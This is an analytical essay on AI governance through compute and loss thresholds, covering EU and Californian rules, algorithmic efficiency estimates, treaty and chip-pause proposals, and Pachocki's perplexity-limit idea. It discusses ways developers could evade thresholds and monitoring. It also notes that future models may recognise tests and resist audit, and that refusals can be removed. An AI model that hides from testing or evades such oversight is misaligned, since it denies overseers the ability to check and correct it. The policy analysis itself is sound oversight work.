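The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, this mainly postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems and left the core requirements unchanged. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold itself, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. By April the Commission had not committed to an update, according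 to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

### Models just above and below a threshold

If two models were pretrained in the same way, one with 0.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other with 1.01 × 10²⁵, the second would have about 0.3% less reducible loss and score less than 0.1 points higher on the Capabilities Index. No practical test could tell them apart, but only the second would exceed the EU threshold.

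This matters little, because the AI Act mostly uses its threshold as the kind of initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, not as a boundary between safe and dangerous models. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and can support this with benchmark scores forecast from scaling laws. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

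The power to designate matters because developers can avoid a threshold with little loss of capability. A developer that planned to use 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could stop just short of 10²⁵ and lose only about one index point. If the duties are expensive to comply with, regulators should expect several models to end up slightly below the threshold, and should examine those too.

### Why small additions have to be counted together

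A developer that increases a model's training compute by 10% gains only 0.4 index points. If it does this 24 times, training compute rises almost tenfold (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8) and the model gains about 9 points, equal to roughly eight months of frontier progress.

A regulator that judged each addition separately would never find a large one. With cumulative counting, a model that starts at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP crosses the EU threshold on the 17th addition. The developer must then notify the Commission, even though the 17th addition improved the model no more than the 16th.

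If each addition equals 10% of the original run instead of 10% of the total so far, a tenfold increase takes 90 additions. A rule written in percentages should therefore specify which base it uses, or a developer could choose the more convenient one.

Heim and Koessler argued for leaving post-training out of the count because it adds so little compute, but this argument has weakened now that RL can use about as much compute as pretraining. They also pointed out that many developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring it each time would be impractical. The one-third rule largely solves this problem, since most companies that adapt a model can tell without careful measurement that they are far below the limit. Their remaining point, that scaling laws describe only pretraining, is still a good one, because a cumulative total counts RL and pretraining compute equally even though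 a unit of each can improve a model by very different amounts.

### Objections to compute thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that governments were relying too much on these compute thresholds. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable or consistent, and that thresholds ignore ways to increase a model's capabilities after training. Heim and Koessler report that she also expects thresholds to become obsolete quickly.

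The evidence on post-training supports much of Hooker's argument. For example, ranking GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training compute would probably put them in the wrong order of capability. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges why the laws use compute, which is as an initial filter. Such a filter can tolerate some mistakes, and test results and user numbers come too late to serve as one.

That reply works best when the filter wrongly selects a harmless model, because an examination can correct the mistake. A dangerous model that the filter misses might never be examined, and the EU's power to designate models helps only if someone has already noticed the danger.

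Developers can also try to stay below a threshold. Ansari cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using a lot of compute at inference. The European guidelines cover much of the first three, because they count a provider's own fine-tuning and the compute behind any existing parameters it builds into a new model. Inference is the clearest gap, since none of the laws and codes in Ansari's comparison attaches duties to it.

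Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation when it answers. At the rate Ruiloba Portilla estimated, cutting training compute by a factor of 100 takes about 600 times as much inference compute for every answer. This would be too expensive for a product with millions of users. An attacker who needs only a few good answers might accept the expense, although smaller models sometimes stop improving before they match larger ones, however long they reason.

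*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned before SB 53, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the measure as well as the number. This seems right, because raising or lowering a compute threshold wouldn't help with a capability that depends mainly on inference.

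### From a filter to a ban

A treaty like the one the research institute MIRI has proposed would instead prohibit training above a compute threshold. No later examination could then correct for a threshold set too high or too low.

This is a reason to set a limit well below the level that seems dangerous. Suppose the parties to a treaty believe that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP of ordinary pretraining. Post-training enhancements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, and estimates of training compute might be wrong by 30%. To allow for a 20-fold gain and a 30% error, the limit would have to be about 26 times lower, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies then couldn't train a new model with as much compute as Llama 3 70B, which few people would have considered dangerous in itself.

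A ban also needs a rule for models that already exist. Suppose a treaty sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the limit applies to cumulative training, developers can't train any of today's largest models further, even to fix a safety problem. If it applies only to new training, a developer could add 10²⁴ FLOP to a model like Grok 4. That would be almost worthless as pretraining, since it is only 0.2% more compute, but it would be enough for over 300 RL runs like the one Cheng and colleagues did.

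A treaty therefore probably needs a separate, much lower limit for further training of existing models. No realistically enforceable compute limit would stop the smallest harmful modifications, such as removing a model's refusals. Preventing these would require other rules, for example on who may hold a powerful model's parameters.

Governments can also limit chips instead of training. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. At half their peak speed, 760 H100s could do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, slightly more than the EU threshold. A limit on chips is easier to check than a limit on training, but it restricts how fast a company can train, not how much in total.

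### What a compute cap costs those who comply

Diminishing returns also reduce how much a developer loses by using less compute. A December 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, applied this to whether the US could slow AI development without China taking the lead. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so American companies that gave up a large share of theirs would lose less of their lead than one might expect, especially while China is short of chips.

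The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. On past trends, that should put them about 13 months ahead. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each halving of compute corresponds to a delay of a little over three months. The slope that Ho and colleagues found gives a somewhat shorter delay if we convert index points into time at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

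| Share of compute given up | Ground lost, from the Institute for Progress estimate | Ground lost, from Ho and colleagues' slope |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 months | 2 months |
| Three quarters | 6.5 months | 5 months |
| Nine tenths | 11 months | 8 months |

Whether the US could do this and stay ahead depends on how much of its lead remains. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese models trail by six or seven months in practice, because their developers learn so much from American ones. On these figures, American companies could halve their compute and stay ahead, but giving up three quarters would use up most or all of the lead. The article's author thinks the true lead is about two months longer, because American companies keep their best models private for a while. Chinese companies would also have less to copy if American progress slowed.

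The political obstacle may be larger than the technical one. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

If a cap that halves a company's compute sets the company back only two or three months, it delays dangerous capabilities by only that long too. Reducing risk substantially would take a larger cut, which would also set the company back further.

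These figures describe a single cut, after which both sides' compute grows at the same rate. A cap at a fixed amount of compute sets the capped side back further every year. If the leader's compute stayed at its current level while a rival with a sixteenth as much increased its compute fivefold a year, the rival would catch up in about 21 months. A treaty that bound both sides would avoid this, but only if each could verify that the other was complying.

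## How quickly does a fixed compute threshold go out of date?

Laws and treaties set compute thresholds as fixed numbers, but developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Researchers measure this progress in algorithmic efficiency by g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. If g is 3, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take 3 × 10²⁴ in a year. Published estimates of g range from about 3 to 60, so predictions of how much compute it will take in a few years to match a model trained at today's threshold can differ by orders of magnitude.

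### Estimating the rate

The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results from over 200 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, on standard sets of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which each parameter and each training token counts for more every year:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

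Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which means effective compute grows by a factor g of about 2.8 each year. The paper's 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months gives a g between 1.8 and 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

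That estimate covers only pretraining and stops before reasoning models. Newer estimates start from what finished models can do. Performance rises partly because developers use more compute and partly because they use it better. If researchers know how much performance extra compute buys when the algorithms stay the same, they can attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms:

ln g = (yearly rise in performance) / (rise in performance per unit of ln compute) − ln c

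where c is the factor by which training compute grows each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies this to METR's time horizons and gets a g of about 3.5. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this includes post-training, but the slope for compute comes from only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated g at about 6, with a very wide interval, using the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their figures, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and each unit of ln compute added 0.168 on average. Effective compute therefore grew about 26-fold a year (e^(0.55/0.168)). If raw compute grew fivefold, algorithms account for the remaining factor of 5.3. The estimate is so uncertain because 0.168 is an average of three slopes, the steepest of which gives a g of 3.1 and the shallowest about 20. Ho and colleagues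 also compared models directly and got values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, which they call "quite unreliable".

The highest estimates of how fast compute requirements fall are for matching a capability some model already has. Scher, a researcher at MIRI, estimated in December 2025 that the compute needed for this falls 16- to 60-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, gives an overall range of 3- to 60-fold a year.

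### Why the estimates differ

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. An estimate based on pretraining loss leaves out everything developers have learned about reinforcement learning and reasoning. An estimate of how quickly trailing developers catch up includes those gains and the benefits of copying, so a catch-up rate of 60 doesn't mean that algorithms became 60 times better. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that developers who trail by a few months can use efficiency gains the leaders have already proven, and can train on the same RL environments or specialised datasets for less money. They can also distil the leaders' models.

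The rate also depends on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 work implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern components from a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even after adding other innovations from the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

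Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain when they extrapolate to 2023 compute levels. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data contributes a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

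A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is 2.5-fold a year, while a 100-fold gain is only 1.5-fold. The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. But if the finding is right, efficiency may improve more slowly as a capability comes to require less compute. Each new method reduces the size of the training run a developer needs, and the next method may help less on that smaller run.

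Growth in compute may also explain some of the apparent progress over time. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so methods that work better at scale would have seemed to improve every year even if nobody had invented anything new. If developers stopped building larger models, measured progress could slow too.

### Which rate does a regulator need?

If a treaty aims to stop anyone from reaching a capability that no model yet has, its parties need to know how quickly the compute required for that capability is falling, with post-training included. A rate of 60 is probably too high, because there is no stronger model to distil and no proven recipe to copy. A rate of 3 leaves out post-training, so it is probably too low for current methods. The estimates of 3.5 and 6 come closest, though the data behind the estimate of 6 are also consistent with 20.

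Lawmakers writing a domestic law may care more about how quickly the abilities of today's best models spread to small companies and criminals. The catch-up rate is the right one for that purpose, because these followers can copy and distil.

These estimates are based on text prediction, general benchmarks and, for the time horizon, mostly software tasks, so none of them measures a dangerous ability directly. The compute needed to train a model that can plan an attack with a biological weapon, for example, could fall faster or slower than these estimates suggest, particularly if a developer trains on that subject alone.

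### What a threshold is worth after three years

If a capability takes T operations to train today and g stays constant, then after t years it takes

T / g^t

The table starts from 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| Years from now | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
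| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

About 625 H100s running at half their peak speed can do 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Three years later, 23 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time if the compute required falls by a factor (g) of 3 each year, and three H100s could do it if g is 6.

The last column can't be a realistic forecast for a model trained from scratch, because a single A100 at full speed does 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in under two days. A rate of 60 more plausibly describes how fast followers catch up soon after a capability appears than a trend that continues for years.

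Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible eventually if efficiency kept improving, for example once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. After about nine years of progress at g = 3, or six years at g = 6, one H100, a much more powerful data-centre chip, could match Grok 4's training run in a year. It would take longer if efficiency gains are smaller at smaller scales.

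### A hidden increment in days of progress

The same formula converts a hidden training increment into time. If a developer secretly uses a fraction x more compute than the rules allow, it gets a model that a compliant developer could train ln(1 + x)/ln(g) years later.

| Extra compute | Equivalent progress at g = 3 | Equivalent progress at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 32 days | 19 days |
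| 30% | 87 days | 53 days |
| 2 times | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 15 months |

A hidden 10% of ordinary pretraining is therefore equivalent to about a month of efficiency progress at g = 3 and under three weeks at g = 6. The 30% error that the EU accepts in compute estimates is equivalent to less than three months. If a threshold is right when lawmakers write it, three years later it is too high by a factor of 27 at g = 3 and 216 at g = 6. For a limit on individual training runs, regular updates therefore matter far more than measuring each run to within a few per cent.

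This comparison applies only to extra pretraining in a single run, not to accounting errors across a fleet of chips or to post-training in a new domain.

### Lowering the threshold

Barnett argues that a training threshold works only if training a dangerous model requires a large, monitored cluster and models below the threshold stay harmless. Efficiency gains undermine both conditions. Governments can lower the threshold so that models below it are harmless again, but they then have to find and monitor smaller clusters.

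In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post about their research on finding hidden chips, Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether every policy has a "breakdown point", a size below which governments can no longer enforce it. With an estimate of g, we can calculate when a capability will need little enough compute to fall below that size. Suppose inspectors can't reliably find a hidden site with 1,000 H100s, which could do 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would come within reach of such a site in 3.8 years at g = 3 or 2.3 years at g = 6.

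A treaty could lower its threshold automatically every year, but negotiators would have to guess the rate. If they divide the threshold by 3 each year and the true g is 6, it will be eight times too high after three years. The opposite mistake would make it eight times too low and prohibit harmless training. A better approach would be to test the best models trained with well under the permitted compute, and adjust the threshold when those models get close to a dangerous capability. This would measure capability directly, though it would miss any method that a developer keeps secret.

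### Raising it to follow the frontier

A fixed threshold can also become too low if lawmakers want it to single out the few most advanced models. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run will be 125 times bigger after three years, and a threshold that once covered only the leading models will cover many ordinary ones.

Raising the threshold 125-fold would keep the number of regulated developers small. But a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start would then need only 3.7 × 10²³ at g = 3, about 3,400 times less than the new threshold. Raising the threshold is reasonable if the law is meant to examine models more capable than any before them, or if society has learned to cope with what older models can do, but it is not reasonable for a capability that stays just as dangerous as the compute needed to reach it falls.

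The forum post *AI breakout time* also argues against a high limit in a pause. Existing models help researchers build their successors, so a violator needs less time to advance by a given amount if the permitted models are more capable. The post infers this from how developers already use AI in research, which is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Restricting the chips

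Governments can instead limit the inputs to training, so that potential violators have less compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows why this matters even if both sides comply, using a model of a plan in which the US and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Their chip stocks keep growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier. Cooperation holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country gains from cooperating. Even if monitoring costs half as much as assumed, cooperation lasts just under 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, cooperation fails from the start.

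Better algorithms would shorten that time further. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need a little over six years to do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the site doubled its chips within a year and g is 3, it could then train an equally good model in about one year.

The "hardwired pause" would stop the supply of chips that can train frontier models. More than two dozen researchers proposed it in an October 2026 working paper, and three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, describe it in an article for Mint. Factories would switch to inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly but are impractical for training new ones. Some could have a single model's design and parameters built into the hardware. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon comes along. A pause would remove that drawback. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new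 ones became available.

Enforcement would rely on a chip supply chain concentrated in a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it gets its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They think that halting production would be feasible as a last resort, and that a factory able to make frontier AI chips would currently be too large and complex to keep secret.

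Fithian and Holliday told Nautilus that the pause could last about ten years. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train, and he argues that a violation on that scale would be very hard to hide. His argument is persuasive at the start of a pause, but much less so after ten years of normal progress in algorithms. Starting from 100,000 chips, the table shows how many would then be enough to train a model as good as Astra in the same time.

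| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 times | 31,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 times | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 times | 410 | 2 |
| 6 times | 13 | 1 |

A model well beyond Astra would need more chips, but if training efficiency triples each year (g = 3), governments would gain only about two more years from a requirement ten times as large. The number of chips needed would stay above 10,000 for a decade only if efficiency improved by no more than about 26% a year. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that the pause could continue for a decade or more depending on factors such as gains in training efficiency, and that violations may become easier to hide as algorithms improve.

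Progress might slow that much during a hardwired pause. Researchers need training-capable chips to test new training methods, and the pause would gradually remove those chips. The results from Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that efficiency improves slowly when models don't get larger. But both points are uncertain, and the proposal would allow "scientific preserves" where researchers could openly use training-capable chips. Any gains in training efficiency made there would shorten the pause.

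### Restricting the research

Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Even partly slowing progress would help. In the formula above, reducing g from 3 to 1.7 halves the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, so a threshold stays useful for twice as long.

Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Barnett thinks it would be hard to recruit these researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing, because so few people can advance the frontier. But researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified projects. Interviews would also be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves. Algorithms are also harder to take back than chips, and Barnett rates algorithmic progress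 as almost impossible to reverse.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using automated classifiers to search AI models' inputs and outputs for prohibited research. This works only on monitored chips. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would need to monitor nearly all relevant clusters to be confident that nobody was using AI for prohibited research. Otherwise, a country could develop a better method on a small secret cluster and use it for a larger training run elsewhere. Inspectors would have a second chance to catch the violation only if that run used monitored chips.

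## Could limits be set on loss instead of compute?

Compute thresholds go out of date because developers keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less compute. A limit on loss wouldn't have this problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit on 22 November 2026 in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki thinks a model's abilities, including ones nobody expected, come from pretraining, and that fine-tuning, RL and prompting then draw out the ones developers want. He therefore thinks the best indicator of AI progress is how well a pretrained model predicts data it hasn't seen.

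He published OpenAI's own losses as a first step. They come from the company's internal code. Hindustan Times describes the test data as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI kept out of training. The probabilities in the table again assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
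| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone, and would then set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects models in the next window to be harder to audit and better at recognising when they are being tested.

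The proposal is still an outline. According to PYMNTS, Pachocki set no first limit and no date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that neither his essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing to the proposal.

### Better methods count too

Microsoft offers an example of how a compute count can miss a model's strength. In October 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, told staff that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. Business Insider reported this, and Mint relayed it in *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*.

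In November, Microsoft measured its model on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Suleyman put the model's log-perplexity at 0.819, "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This is a more modest claim than "stronger", but if the figure of a quarter is right, the two models reached similar losses with very different amounts of compute.

Microsoft used 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). At half their peak 16-bit speed, these chips could do about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, though this is a rough estimate because Microsoft's actual utilisation could be much lower. By this estimate, if OpenAI used four times as much compute, its base model is well above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while Microsoft's is below it. A limit on loss would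 treat the two models alike, whatever their compute totals were.

A fourfold saving is worth 15 months of progress if efficiency triples every year, or nine months if it increases sixfold. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, said perplexity may not be exactly the right metric but is much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of how AI is speeding up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on, and hopes other companies will publish theirs.

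The advantage of a loss limit would grow if AI systems took over more of this research. Pachocki thinks they could produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. Such advances would make a compute threshold go out of date even faster, but a loss limit would still apply at the same point.

A limit on loss would also cover small additions to pretraining that add up, because the regulator wouldn't need to count them or decide which total each percentage refers to.

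### How finely can loss be measured?

Loss is easier to measure precisely than a benchmark score because every token provides evidence. Suppose the loss floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50 and the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 applies to it. Then 10% more compute lowers a loss of 0.76 by 0.0044. If the difference between two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 37,000 tokens are enough to detect that drop with 80% power. Detecting the same increase in compute with questions like those in GPQA Diamond would take roughly 31,000 questions, even with paired analysis.

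Tokens in the same file aren't independent. If this made the standard error three times as large, the test would need about 330,000 tokens, which is still easy to collect. Detecting a 1% increment would take about 3.3 million tokens, without correcting for this dependence. Chance differences between training runs would make it hard to attribute such a small change to extra compute, but a limit on loss applies whatever caused the change, so the inspector only has to compare the measured loss with the limit.

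A limit on loss is harder to plan for than a limit on compute, because a developer has to forecast a run's final loss. Videau and colleagues found errors in such forecasts ranging from 0.7% in the best case to 5.2%, which would be 0.005 to 0.036 at a loss of 0.70. A developer can watch the loss during the run and stop early. But the loss falls quickly when the learning rate comes down at the end, so a little more training could take an unfinished checkpoint from 0.72 to below 0.70.

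### Do smaller gains bring larger leaps near the floor?

Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears its floor, but he thinks each small reduction will then bring a larger leap in intelligence. A barely visible fall in loss could therefore mean a big gain in capability, which challenges the lenient argument about small increments.

The scaling laws offer a reason to believe him. For compute-optimal runs,

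L − E = K · C^(−0.178)

where L is the loss, E the floor, C the compute and K a constant. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Combining the two gives

capability = a − b · ln(L − E)

where a and b are constants. The capability gained per unit of loss is b/(L − E), which grows without limit as the loss approaches the floor. The table uses an invented floor of 0.50 and the average slope from Ho and colleagues.

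| Fall in loss | Compute needed | Gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 to 0.89 | 1.3 times | 1.1 points |
| 0.76 to 0.74 | 1.6 times | 1.8 points |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 1.8 times | 2.4 points |
| 0.55 to 0.53 | 18 times | 11 points |

The same 0.02 fall in loss adds ten times as much capability in the last row as in the first, but it takes far more compute. Under these formulas, 10% more compute adds 0.4 index points no matter how close the model's loss is to the floor. So Pachocki can be right about small falls in loss even if small increments of ordinary pretraining don't become dangerous.

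They would become dangerous if capability rose much more steeply with compute than Ho and colleagues found, or jumped at a particular loss. Whether a gain counts as a "leap" also depends on the scale used to measure it. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that equal steps on the Capabilities Index need not represent equal gains in ability, just as going from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same gain as going from 115 to 130.

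### How far OpenAI's series supports this

OpenAI's main example of a leap is the model with a loss of 0.76, which began producing groundbreaking mathematics after the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. Suppose the model it replaced had a loss of about 0.82, like GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For loss floors between 0.30 and 0.65, a fall from 0.82 to 0.76 takes 2 to 12 times as much effective compute. So the example may show that a moderate fall in loss can matter a lot, but it is little evidence of what 1% or 10% more compute would do.

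It is also hard to tell how much of the jump came from the lower loss. A newer model may have better post-training or more time to reason. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the results but points out that many things improve over time, so a correlation between loss and mathematical ability doesn't show that one caused the other.

The series also doesn't show that models are close to the floor. If they were, loss should be falling more slowly, other things equal. Instead, OpenAI's curve fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation. Faster investment could hide the start of a slowdown, but for now the leaps near the floor are a prediction.

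The next window, a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, is even less certain. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what will appear next. A few loss levels from one company, each matched with an ability after the fact, aren't enough to predict where the next jump will occur.

Microsoft's model could provide an independent test of whether pretraining loss largely determines how capable a model can become. If it does, Microsoft's model should perform nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol after equally good post-training. Post-training was still under way when Exame described the model in October.

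### The unknown floor makes a limit hard to set

Regulators can't tell how far away a given limit is unless they know the floor. The table again uses the refitted Chinchilla exponent, which comes from general text and may be wrong for code.

| Assumed floor | Fall in loss from 10% more compute at 0.76 | Compute to go from 0.76 to 0.70 | Extra compute hidden by an error of 0.01 at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
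| 0.30 | 0.008 | 2.2 times | 15% |
| 0.50 | 0.004 | 4.4 times | 33% |
| 0.65 | 0.002 | 84 times | 250% |

If the floor is 0.30, a developer could reach a loss limit of 0.70 with its next large run, but if the floor is 0.65, the limit might not matter for years without much better methods. An inspector can tolerate a measurement error of 0.01 when the floor is 0.30. When it is 0.65, the same error could mean that a model measured at 0.70 was trained with three and a half times the compute its loss suggests. Loss therefore has to be measured more precisely near the floor, which is where Pachocki thinks small gains matter most.

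### Can companies compare their losses?

Loss per token depends on how a company splits text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens needs fewer of them for the same file, so each token carries more of the uncertainty. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token on code, and its tokens average 4 bytes. That is 0.29 bits per byte. A model whose tokens average 4.4 bytes would have a loss of 0.88 nats per token if it predicted the same code equally well. The difference of 0.08 comes entirely from the tokenizer, and it is as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

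Microsoft avoided this problem because it uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI. It also had access to OpenAI's test data, which Suleyman calls a special case.

The tokenizer may even distort OpenAI's own series. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer uses 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, so the nearly flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could hide some progress. According to thezvi, Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. A single change of tokenizer at GPT-4o wouldn't explain the rapid fall in loss since GPT-5.3.

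Bits per byte also doesn't solve the problem of choosing the data. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well without necessarily being better at biology. Pachocki makes a similar point about GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data makes their performance on code a poor guide to their general abilities. A model trained on other parts of OpenAI's codebase could also score better just by learning the company's habits. A small test set may precisely measure the difference between two models on that code and still be a poor sample of everything else.

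Pachocki believes that developers can find measures that transfer between companies if they commit to transparency, and he also suggests testing old and new models on general text. thezvi would at first accept figures that can't be compared between companies, because the trend within each company is already informative. Those trends are enough for tracking progress, but setting the same limit for every company requires a measure that can be compared between them.

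### Progress that doesn't lower the loss

Pachocki lists post-training among the measure's weaknesses, and the flat stretch in OpenAI's series shows that this one is serious. Even after accounting for the tokenizer's effect on loss, a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss might have allowed much of the progress in reasoning models up to late 2025. A developer facing a limit of 0.70 could stop pretraining at 0.71 and use the rest of its compute for RL.

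He replies that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, so a limit on the base model also limits what developers can get from it. Shen and colleagues found that models with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, which supports this to some extent. But his reply doesn't help an overseer estimate how much more ability developers could draw out of a given base model, and between 2023 and 2025 they were able to draw out a lot.

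A limit on loss would also miss changes in what a model tends to do, such as the removal of its refusals. Pachocki's limits would use other measurements alongside perplexity, but he doesn't specify which. Those measurements would have to cover such changes.

Google DeepMind researchers point out in coverage by PYMNTS that a low loss doesn't prove accuracy either. A model that predicts text well will also predict the mistakes people commonly write.

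### How could an outsider check a reported loss?

Calculating the loss takes little compute, because an inspector only has to run the model on the test text. Microsoft's model uses 80 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so processing a million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One A100 at full speed could do that in under nine minutes, though holding the whole model in memory would take many chips.

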